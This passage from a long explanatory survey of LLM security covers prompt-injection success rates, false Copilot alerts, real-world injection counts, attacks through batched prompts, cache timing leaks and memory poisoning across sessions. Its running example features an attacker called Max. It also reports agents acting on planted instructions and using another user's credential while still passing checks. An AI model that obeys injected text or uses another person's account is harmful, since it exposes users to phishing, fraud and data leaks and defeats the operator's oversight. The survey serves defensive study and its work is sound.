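They calculated that figure from the five rates and did not run a separate experiment. The published numbers fit rates of 0, 0, 60, 100 and 100 per cent. Of the ten ways to choose three wordings out of five, nine include at least one wording that always works. The tenth consists of the two that never work and the one that works 60 per cent of the time. The average is (9 × 100 + 60) ÷ 10, or 96 per cent. The same calculation gives 82 per cent for two wordings.

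So the 96 per cent depends on having five paraphrases of an idea that already worked. For the configuration-block version, the five rates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent with a mean of 14, so one paraphrase must have worked 70 per cent of the time and the other four never. Trying three of the five once each would then succeed about 42 per cent of the time. When the researchers wrote 13 new pages around fresh pretexts, none worked in 130 trials. But some of those pretexts did work, at rates of up to 60 per cent, when the researchers put them into the successful checksum page. An attacker who has one working page can therefore produce variants easily, but starting from nothing is harder.

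The figure also assumes that the attacker gets three attempts and that all three reach the model. Max can easily file three tickets, but an attacker whose text must outrank other documents in a search each time has a lower chance of success.

An attack success rate measured with a fixed list of wordings depends at least as much on the list as on the system. A tester who used only the original ten classes would have reported that GPT-4o resisted everything. It is more useful to try many wordings of each attack and report the most successful one, because a real attacker will keep whichever works. An average doesn't show how much the wordings differ, since a mean of 52 per cent could come from five wordings that each work about half the time or, as here, from a mixture of useless and reliable ones.

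The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which were released between May and July 2024 and were about two years old when the paper appeared in August 2026. Chang, Bao and colleagues used the same two OpenAI models for their email tests. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems. Rahman and Kim also tried several of the rewritten pages on the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. They could not tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else in the product was responsible. Changing only the wording can move an attack from never succeeding to always succeeding. This finding is more likely to last than the exact rates, and a developer can check for the effect on any model.

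### False alerts in Copilot's summaries

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026), by the security company Permiso, describes an integrity failure in which emails made Microsoft Copilot add a false security alert to its summaries. Permiso appended instructions to an ordinary business email, and an attacker can hide such instructions with formatting. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot could return a normal one followed by a warning about a sign-in from an unrecognised device and a link for securing the account.

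The email was certain to be retrieved, because the user had asked for a summary of it. How often Copilot followed the planted instructions varied with where the user asked. The "Summarize" button in Outlook refused to process a crude test message, but its summaries of longer, more natural emails sometimes showed traces of the planted text. The Copilot pane beside the message usually ignored or refused the instructions, though not always. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat application, was the most likely to follow them. Users would reasonably assume that all three were the same assistant, and a company that had tested only the pane would have underestimated the risk. Permiso gave no success rates.

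Permiso argues that people trust a tidy summary panel more than the email underneath it, so they are more likely to click. This is believable, but Permiso did not test it on users. At the support desk, the same trick would let Max put a fake "session expired" notice into Sara's summary and perhaps get her password.

In some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and built them into the false alert's link, so clicking it could have sent the messages to the attacker. Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within a week, finished rolling out a fix on 11 March, and listed the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day.

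### How often this happens outside laboratories

The broadest count comes from the survey that Khodayari and colleagues published in April 2026. They searched about half of the web addresses in the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 31,206 matches, including those from the server catalogues. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, and confirmed about half. The confirmed cases in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or at least eight in every million.

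The reviewers also judged what each injection was for, sometimes giving one more than one aim:

| Apparent aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
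| Extract data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the system's instructions and four targeted other secrets. Site operators had written 78 per cent of the injections, while visitors, who are in Max's position, had written only 1.4 per cent. But the survey did not cover email or support tickets and would have missed most pages behind a login, so it can't show that data theft is rare in those places. Malicious injections may also be increasing. Google, which also studied Common Crawl data, reported 32 per cent more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025.

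Evidence about email comes mainly from companies that sell email security. Scholten and Filar (2026) of Sublime Security wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injections the company was seeing in real use tried to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as harmless. Some attackers did this by hiding long stretches of dull filler text in the message rather than instructions. Luke Wescott of Sublime told IT Brew that the attackers were "seeing what they can get away with".

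By the autumn, attackers were also writing for the recipient's assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found a campaign whose emails showed the recipient a password-protected attachment and contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. It did not say how widespread the campaign was.

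*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud of this kind that Sublime observed on 22 October. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, posed as messages from the head of their own company, and carried invoices for about $88,000. They also contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, to forward the email and its PDF to what appeared to be an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attackers apparently hoped that the company would pay an invoice sent from the controller's mailbox, which would not require any data to leave the company. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it.

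Counting messages that contain invisible characters can greatly overstate the number of prompt injections. Microsoft (2026) built a search for the same kind of invisible characters to find hidden instructions in email. On 9 February 2026, the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. A sample of the flagged messages contained no instructions to an AI system. A phishing campaign was using the characters to break up words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them.

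Criminals seem to expect a market for attack tools. Underhill (2026) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint, another security company, reported in July that sellers were advertising tools for making malicious emails and PDFs, some from about $150 a month. Proofpoint had not established that anyone was exploiting these techniques widely.

All of this is evidence of attempts. Neither Mascellino nor Trent reports a payment or leak resulting from the emails they describe, and the model tests show only what an assistant might have done. But the lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none, because email security companies see messages as they arrive and may never learn what an assistant later did with them. In the fraud that Sublime found, a successful attack would also have looked like a financial controller forwarding an invoice to the accounts department.

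## Several users' requests in one model call

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's text reached the model as material for someone else's request. Some applications put several users' requests into one context because it is cheaper. Anyone who can send a request can then try to change the answers the others receive.

### How batch prompting works

Suppose the shop adds an assistant that answers customers directly. The questions are short, but every answer depends on the shop's long delivery and returns rules. With one call per question, the shop pays for the model to read the rules each time. In batch prompting, the software collects several questions, numbers them and puts them after a single copy of the rules. The model writes numbered answers, and the software splits them and sends each one to the customer who asked.

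The context is a shared prefix *P* followed by the requests *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, and the output is the answers *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Each answer *r*ᵢ should depend only on *P* and *q*ᵢ, so that replacing any other request leaves it unchanged. Nothing in the model enforces this. The model reads all the requests before it writes the first answer, and it can draw on any of them for each answer. If Max ends his question with an instruction about "every answer", the model may also apply it to Ben's answer.

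Max can also use his own answer to steal other users' data. If his text makes the model repeat Ben's question in answer three, which is Max's, the software will send the question to him.

Engineers also use "batching" to mean a model server processing many separate prompts at once on the same hardware. This attack doesn't apply to that kind of batching, because each prompt keeps its own context.

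### A benchmark of 8,000 batches

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured how often one request can change the answers in its batch. They took 200 school mathematics problems and 200 reading-comprehension questions and grouped them in fives, which gave 80 batches. GPT-4o drafted the attack instructions, and the researchers kept 150 after removing similar ones. Fifty were content attacks, which add something to every answer, such as a link to a phishing site. The other 100, 50 for each type of question, were reasoning attacks, which change the answer itself, for instance by subtracting one from every number. They tested each batch with 50 content attacks and 50 reasoning attacks, for a total of 8,000 test cases. They always put the instruction at the end of one randomly chosen question.

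GPT-4o then judged how many of the five answers had followed the injected instruction. Its judgements matched a manual review of a sample 98.5 per cent of the time. The table gives average attack success rates with no defence, with an added instruction to treat each question independently, and with an attack designed to cancel that added instruction.

| Model | No defence | "Treat independently" | Attack on that instruction |
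|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 cases) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

Without a defence, no model refused an attacked batch or flagged it as unsafe. Reasoning attacks cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 92.0 to 24.6 per cent. Content attacks only lowered it to 90.3 per cent, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would hardly notice the phishing links.

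The judge's count ran from zero to five, so it included the attacker's own answer, which slightly inflates the rates. Even if the attacker's answer changed every time, the attacks must have changed at least 90 per cent of the other answers with GPT-4o and 53 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B.

A more serious reservation is that the undefended prompts mostly gave formatting guidance, with apparently no sign that the questions came from different people. Many of the attacks were also innocuous, such as a demand to start every answer with an encouraging phrase, so a model that took the whole batch for one person's work had good reason to comply. The second column is the fairer test because the added instruction told the model that each question came from a different user and that it should resist phrases like "every question". With that instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored almost every attack, while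 Qwen2.5 7B's results hardly changed.

The attacker tried to cancel the instruction by claiming that all the questions came from the same person. This restored most of the attack's success against GPT-4o but had little effect on Claude. The same one-sentence defence can therefore be nearly complete with one model and almost worthless with another, so an operator who relies on it has to test it again whenever the model changes. Claude's result covers only instructions aimed at the whole batch, the kind described in the defensive prompt. Yue and Yao did not test an instruction aimed at a single neighbouring question.

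The attack worked best when the malicious question came first in the batch, and it generally worked better from the last position than from the middle. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was up to 27 percentage points higher from the first position than from the middle. Batch size mattered much less. Going from five questions to ten lowered the success rate by four to five points for the two smallest models and by about two points or less for the others, so one malicious request in a batch of ten spoils nearly twice as many answers as one in a batch of five.

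When Yue and Yao replaced the added content with hate speech, the attack's success rate fell to 30.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.1 per cent for Claude, but was still 95.1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models were evidently reacting to the offensive language, not to one user's text changing another's answer.

### Detecting an attacked batch

Yue and Yao also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of the batch and predicts whether the batch contains an attack. They tested it only on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and report an accuracy of about 95 per cent. For attack instructions that were not in the probe's training data, the reported averages are 93.2 per cent for Llama and 92.1 per cent for Qwen. The Llama figure is doubtful, because the four results listed beside it average 94.3 and are identical to four of Qwen's results from the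 easier test.

An operator could use such a probe to flag suspicious batches and rerun their requests one at a time. False alarms would then do little harm, but every miss would leave a whole batch exposed. The operator would also need access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally don't give their customers.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B that carry the instruction from one question to another's answer. Attention heads are the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one word, so that the instruction applied to "every answer" in the attack prompt and to "this answer" in the harmless one. While the model processed the attack prompt, they replaced the activations of one head at a time with those from the harmless prompt, and measured the change in the probability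 that the model would write the attacker's text next. A few heads had a large effect, and these attended mostly to the attack instruction. The analysis used five content attacks and 100 batches on one small model. It doesn't yet provide a defence, because the model may also use the same heads for legitimate requests.

### Newer models and a different harm

The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and January 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones. The rates in the table show that the attack is possible and that some models are much more vulnerable than others, but they don't show how often it would work today.

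*Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but for jailbreaking. It put one harmful question, of a kind that models normally refuse, among several harmless ones and counted how often the model answered it. Such an attack can succeed without changing anyone else's answer, so the results can't replace a new run of Yue and Yao's benchmark.

GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash answered none of 100 harmful questions when asked them one at a time, but answered 52, 66 and 53 per cent, respectively, when the questions were in batches. A few extra questions produced most of the effect. In batches of seven, GPT-5.3 answered the harmful question 51 per cent of the time when it came first and 33 per cent when it came last. In open models, Kim and colleagues found that the internal signal associated with refusing weakened as the batch grew. Training the models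 to prefer the safe response on 500 example batches cut the average rate of harmful answers from 41.3 to 0.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 28.3 to 0.3 per cent for Phi-4. Kim and colleagues did not test the trained models against an attacker who adapts to the training.

Safety tests on single questions are a poor guide to how a model handles batches, even for models from 2026. The same applies to filters. Llama Guard 4, a model that screens inputs, flagged 92 per cent of the harmful questions on their own but only 27 per cent in batches of nine. Operators who batch requests should therefore screen each one before combining them.

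### Shared and separate calls

The obvious remedy is to give each request its own call. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, compared the two arrangements in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o mini controlled a team of robots. By default, a single call received every robot's observations and returned an action for each robot. The researchers added a false notice to the first robot's observations, which declared a mug and an egg contaminated and told the reader to break them. They then counted the runs in which the second robot acted on the notice:

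| | Notice in the first robot's observations only | Notice in both robots' observations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared call | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A separate call for each robot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With only five runs, a true rate of 45 per cent with separate calls would still produce no cases about one time in 20. But an earlier round of the same shared-call test gave five out of five, and in a three-robot version with separate calls, neither of the two clean robots acted on the notice. The result is also expected, because a model can't follow text it never receives.

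Separate calls did not help the robot that read the notice. Its attempts to carry out the attack rose from an average of 0.8 per run to 4.4, because in the shared call the model had assigned most of the breaking to the other robot. At the support desk, a separate call would keep Max's text away from Ben's answer, but the shop would still have to restrict lookups in Max's call to his own record.

The robots also still shared a planning step and a memory, so the separation was incomplete. In three of five runs, the planner read the notice and added tasks such as breaking the mug to the second robot's list, although that robot ignored them. The researchers also tried rewording the notice so that breaking the egg seemed to protect the food the second robot was carrying. That text reached the robot through the shared memory, and in one of five runs it broke the egg. An operator who separates the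 final calls therefore also has to look for earlier steps that mix users' text, such as a joint summary. The next section covers the further problems raised by memory that outlasts a session.

In the shared calls, the notice affected only robots listed later in the prompt, so Nagaraja and colleagues suggest placing untrusted input last. In a single call, the model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so their explanation that it chose the first robot's action before reading the notice can't be right. Yue and Yao's attacks also worked from the last question in a batch, even though the answers to all the other questions come earlier, so ordering the requests by trust is at best a weak precaution.

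### What separate calls cost

Take a prefix of 2,000 tokens and five requests of 100 tokens each. Sent separately, they repeat the prefix five times. Most of that cost disappears with prompt caching, in which the provider keeps the results of processing a prefix and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. The sums below express everything in ordinary input tokens:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost |
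|---|---|---|
| One call for all five | 2,000 + 5 × 100 | 2,500 |
| Five calls, no caching | 5 × (2,000 + 100) | 10,500 |
| Five calls, cached tokens at a tenth of the price | 2,000 + 4 × 200 + 5 × 100 | 3,300 |
| The same, with a 25 per cent surcharge for storing the prefix | 2,500 + 4 × 200 + 5 × 100 | 3,800 |

The last row is closest to what providers now charge. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing a prefix for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back usually costs a tenth of the normal price, or a twentieth or a fortieth for some of the newest models. For its recent models, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price to store a prefix, and a tenth or a twentieth to read it.

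On Claude Opus 5.5, where cache reads cost a twentieth of the normal input price, the five separate calls cost as much as 3,400 full-price input tokens, 900 more than the combined call. At $4 per million tokens, that adds about 72 cents per thousand customer requests. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, but the answers cost the same either way if their length doesn't change. With 100-token answers, separate calls would raise the whole bill by 18 per cent.

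Batching keeps more of its advantage on a busy service, because a batched call can also use the cache. Once the prefix is stored, and with cached tokens billed at a tenth of the normal price, a batch of five costs the equivalent of 700 full-price tokens. Five separate calls cost about twice as much, at 1,500, but both totals are much smaller than they would be without caching.

These prices require a minimum prefix length, which is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and between 512 and 4,096 on Anthropic's, depending on the model. A 2,000-token prefix is too short for a few of Anthropic's older models, so the application would be charged the full 10,500 on those. Anthropic also makes a stored prefix available only once the first response has begun, so an application that sends all five calls at once gets no discount. To get the discount, it has to send one call, wait for the response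 to start and then send the rest.

### Timing leaks from shared caches

Caching can leak information between users even without an injected instruction. The model starts answering sooner when the beginning of a prompt is in the cache. If users share a cache, one of them can send a guessed prompt and learn from a quick response that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that these timings can reveal an application's system instructions and other users' sensitive requests.

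Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for cache sharing between customers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of random letters from one account and a prompt that began with the same letters from another. They compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each. Seven providers, including OpenAI, shared at least one model's cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes. Anthropic and OpenAI now state that different organisations never share a cache.

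That protection fails when many people reach the provider through one account. In late 2025, Fahey (2026, *CacheProbe*) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its customers' prompts to many providers. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks did not share a cache between accounts when Fahey called them directly, but all three did when the requests used OpenRouter's own credentials. Every probe at Groq found the other user's prompt in the cache, compared with 4.8 per cent of probes at OpenAI. Sharing between accounts stopped when each user supplied their own key for the provider. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey heard nothing more after granting access to the test code.

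The shop is in the gateway's position, because all its customers' questions reach the provider under the shop's account. Max would have a harder time than Fahey did, because he would have to guess how Ben's question begins and measure small delays through the shop's website, without seeing the provider's count of cached tokens. OpenAI recommends a separate cache key for each customer to help prevent such probing. But then each customer's first request has to store its own copy of the prefix, so five customers with one question each would cost 5 × 2,500 + 500 = 13,000 tokens, more than without caching.

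Caching only the shop's rules is cheaper. Both companies let a developer mark where the stored prefix ends, and the mark should come before any customer's text. Their automatic modes usually put it at the end of the latest message, which stores the customer's question as well. With the mark in the right place, the five calls still cost 3,800 tokens, and a probe could reveal only the shop's instructions.

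### When batching is acceptable

Batching is reasonable when the same person or organisation wrote everything in the batch and is allowed to read all the answers. The shop could safely batch its own product descriptions for translation, or ten questions Sara typed about the returns rules.

The risk depends on who wrote the text in a call, even if a single user sent the whole request. If Sara has the assistant sort 20 tickets in one call, Max's ticket can change the label on Ben's. The shop might accept that risk if its software allows only a fixed list of labels and a wrong label only sends a ticket to the wrong queue. If a label can trigger a refund or close a complaint, the shop should use a separate call for each ticket.

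The shop should not batch questions from different customers when the answers go back to those customers. The risk is greater when the context includes their records or the model can use tools. If the shop still batches some questions, an instruction to treat each one independently is worth adding, but the GPT-4o results show that the shop can't depend on it. For most services, saving less than a dollar per thousand requests doesn't justify letting one customer's text affect another customer's answer.

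## Text from one user that persists into another user's session

Giving each request its own call keeps Max's text out of Ben's answer only if the application saves nothing from Max's call for later use. Many agents do save something, so Max's text can reach Ben days later, in a session where nobody opens Max's ticket.

### What the application keeps between sessions

A shared memory holds notes that any user's session can read and add to. A pooled vector store keeps several customers' documents or notes in one index, and a search ranks them all together unless the software restricts it. Some applications have the model summarise each conversation and carry the summary forward. Others save skills, procedures that an agent writes down after one task and reuses on similar ones. Assistants also read and write ordinary files, which users pass to one another.

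Developers can link sessions by accident. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this problem in Spring AI, a toolkit for building LLM applications. Spring AI's chat memory stores conversations under an ID, and it used a default ID when developers didn't set one. Different users' conversations could then share that ID, exposing one user's data to another. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

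### From Max's ticket to Ben's reply

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a memory that all the staff share, so that it can reuse what it learns about handling tickets.

1. Max's ticket mentions in passing that the shop now asks customers with late parcels to confirm their details on a tracking site, which Max runs. When Sara's session ends, the model writes notes on what it has learnt and includes this.
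2. The software stores the note under Sara's name, because it came from her session. The note no longer mentions that a customer made the claim.
3. Two days later, Sara's colleague Tom asks the assistant to answer Ben. The software searches the memory for notes about late parcels and adds this one to the context.
4. The assistant sends Ben a link to Max's site, and Ben types in his address and card number.

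The attack's chance of success is now the chance that the model saves the text, times the chance that a later search finds it, times the chance that the model then acts on it. A filter that checks Tom's request and Ben's ticket will find nothing wrong, because Max's text arrives as one of the shop's own notes.

Max doesn't need a command to save notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways for text to enter memory: a user's explicit instruction, automatic summaries of conversations, things the agent observes while working, and sharing between agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and agent designs that let attackers exploit such channels. Storage can also make a claim look more reliable than it was. In a test cited in the survey, agents'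 notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

### Planting records by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can corrupt answers meant for another user. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that store each past question with the reasoning used to answer it, and retrieve the most similar records as examples for new questions. All users share one memory bank, and the attacker can only ask questions and read the answers.

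In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under B. The agent's reasoning starts by redirecting from A to B, and the software stores the question with that reasoning. The attacker repeats the question several times, with less of the added claim each time. The agent keeps redirecting because it uses the earlier records as examples. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary-looking question about A followed by false reasoning. When another user asks about A, the search finds such records and the agent copies their reasoning.

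Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2 per cent of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the attack produced the intended false reasoning 76.8 per cent of the time. These models are old, and the attacker has to choose the patient or product in advance. The agents described use a user's feedback to decide whether to keep a record, which is no safeguard here because the attacker is the user giving the feedback.

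### Contamination without an attacker

A record can also mislead another user when nobody intended harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets the wrong number.

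The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired them with related tasks from other users. GPT-4o did all the tasks. Two test sets used a shared memory of past database queries, and the third used a simulated Slack workspace where the agent could see everyone's history. The table shows how often the earlier user's convention changed the later user's result. The last column gives the rates when a model rewrote each interaction before storage to remove personal conventions, or stored nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest.

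| Shared material | No defence | Rewritten before storage |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on MIMIC-III hospital records | 60% | 41% |
| Queries on eICU intensive-care records | 71% | 33% |
| Slack conversation history | 57% | 6% |

The rewriting worked well on conversation but much less well on the database records, which also contained program code. For example, the rewriter removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the rounding function in the saved code, and the agent copied it.

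The rates don't estimate how often this happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors if reused, and tasks related to those conventions. The kind of error is more worrying, since 98 per cent of the failures in the undefended eICU runs were wrong answers with no error message. The same thing could happen at a support desk if Sara told the assistant to waive return fees for one customer and it then waived them for everyone.

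### Another user's entries in the search results

Memory can also leak one user's data to another. Mudgal and colleagues' *MemLeak* (October 2026), as described by Lin and colleagues, traced such leaks to searches of a shared memory store that returned another user's entries. The experiments used synthetic users. Any of three measures could block the leak: giving each user a separate partition, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each search result.

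Access checks have to separate groups within an organisation as well as one organisation from another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of a memory service shared by several groups within one organisation. When an agent requested an entry by its identifier, the service checked only the organisation, so it returned all 164 entries that belonged to groups outside the agent's scope. A search by meaning leaked entries in 43.9 per cent of the 164 forbidden cases and missed 14.3 per cent of the 28 permitted ones. An operator who tests only whether one organisation can read another's data would not notice this problem.

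An attacker can also try to cause such a leak. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how a customer could construct a query whose vector is close to that of another customer's private document, so that a search over their pooled data returns the document.

### Using the wrong person's account

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied what happens when a search returns another user's login details without any attacker involved. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 past logins into one store. With five notes retrieved per task, another user's credential appeared for 84.7 per cent of the apps a task needed, but the agents rarely used another user's credential. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they stated the login as a fact about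 the current user.

The researchers then made the case harder by replacing the user's own credential for one app with another person's. They varied only how the note presented that credential. The table shows the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

| Model | Login record, no owner | Record with owner tag at the end | Account of an earlier session, no owner | Account naming the owner |
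|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns show the effect of the name alone. Across these tasks and an earlier set, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Most of the improvement came from four models, because the other three rarely misused a credential in this format even without the name.

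The first column is a stress test, because the note said the agent could log in with the details and offered no alternative. When So and colleagues put the user's own credential beside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet. But a shared store can by itself leave the agent with only other people's notes. In the shared store they tested, every note retrieved for an app belonged to somebody else 79.5 per cent of the time. When the software supplied only the top note and presented it as the user's record, DeepSeek misused it in 34 to 36 of 60 runs.

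Ordinary success tests can miss the harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using someone else's account. In one of those runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

When the memory was correct, naming the owner made each model succeed at three to five fewer tasks. Naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the software should take the name from the logged-in account rather than have the model infer it.

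### When the same user comes back

Several newer benchmarks test whether text planted in one session affects a later session of the same user. They measure whether an attack survives storage, but not whether it reaches another user.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested a personal assistant that could edit two files. One was a memory file, which the software added to the context of every session. The other was a list of scheduled tasks, which the assistant carried out with no user present. The attacker controlled only something the assistant read, such as an email. The researchers gave each planted instruction five later chances to take effect. All figures are percentages of the attacks attempted.

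| Model | Attack within one session | Scheduled task: planted | First round | Fifth round | Memory: planted | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| GLM-5 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
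| Qwen3 235B | 57.1 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |

Qwen3 was more vulnerable to the scheduled task than to the one-session attack, even though a scheduled task has to work twice, once when it is planted and again when the model acts on it. GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable to the scheduled task. Once an instruction was in a file, it kept working, and by the fifth round successes with scheduled tasks had fallen by only one or two cases out of 30. GPT-5.4's 100% rate of acting on planted scheduled tasks is based on a single case.

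Xu and colleagues also tried marking both files as untrusted when the software showed them to the model. This prevented some planting but almost never stopped an instruction already stored there from taking effect. Telling the agents that they could inspect and edit the files reduced planting, for example from 93.3 to 70.0 per cent for Qwen3's scheduled tasks. However, no agent removed or changed a stored entry in the later rounds. A general warning in the system instructions stopped all planting with Claude, but Claude's score on legitimate tasks fell by 9.3 points. With Qwen3, planting in memory increased under the same warning.

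Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what *Plant, Persist, Trigger* calls a Sleeper Attack, in which the attacker's text enters during one request and takes effect during a later one from the same user. They compared text stored in the conversation history, the memory and a skill. Their 1,896 cases covered seven models and included a direct, one-request version of each attack. Skills were the most vulnerable overall, and models that resisted the direct attack could still fail the delayed one. All three strategies tested succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. The most effective strategy overall corrupted stored information that the agent later relied on. Another language model simulated the tools' output, but the researchers also reproduced the attack with real files and databases in OpenCode, an agent framework.

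The later request can also determine what an attacker gets. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one email plants an instruction that stays dormant until the same user discusses a subject such as health or finance. The system then sends out what the user says.

An agent's vulnerability depends on its memory software as well as its model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks, the longest with 60 sessions. Each sequence contained one poisoned tool result, after which the same agent continued with ordinary work. The benchmark records whether the original poisoned memory entry keeps turning up or the agent writes new ones while working. It also measures the share of later tasks in which the attacker's goal appears, so an attack that works once scores lower than one that works every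 time. All five systems were vulnerable, to widely varying degrees. Adapting the poisoned text to the memory system raised attack success by about 2 to 31 per cent.

If several people share such a memory, the next session may belong to any of them. The rates would not be exactly the same, because a colleague's request may match the stored note less well.

### Files that pass between private memories

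Injected text can spread between users through the files they share, even when their assistants have separate memories. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated user had an assistant with private memory and no direct connection to the other assistants, but the users exchanged reports and other files. An assistant that read a poisoned file saved the file's instructions in its memory and later put them into a new file that another user's assistant read.

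With GPT-5.6 Luna in the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants and passed through as many as eight hand-offs. Each infected assistant sent its new files to the attacker's web service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. Without the service, the text deteriorated as assistants summarised and paraphrased it. Blocking unapproved outgoing connections would therefore remove the mechanism behind this spread, but an assistant could still copy the text without the service.

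### What each control blocks and costs

| Control | What it can block | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each user | Retrieval of another user's entries | Poison in the user's own notes; shared files | Users can't benefit from one another's notes |
| Filter by owner before the search | The same, within a shared store | Entries with a wrong owner or too wide an audience | Someone must keep owners and groups up to date |
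| Ownership check on the results | Another user's entry that a faulty search returned | Private facts already merged into a shared note | Fewer useful results if forbidden entries filled the top places |
| Record of provenance | Use of outsiders' text, if software enforces a rule based on it | Text whose source the record has lost | Extra storage, and some useful outside text withheld |
| Expiry | Use of an entry after its time limit | Harm before then; newer copies | Loss of old but valid notes |
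| Deletion | Further use of a known bad entry | Unrecorded copies and summaries | Loss of good notes that drew on it |

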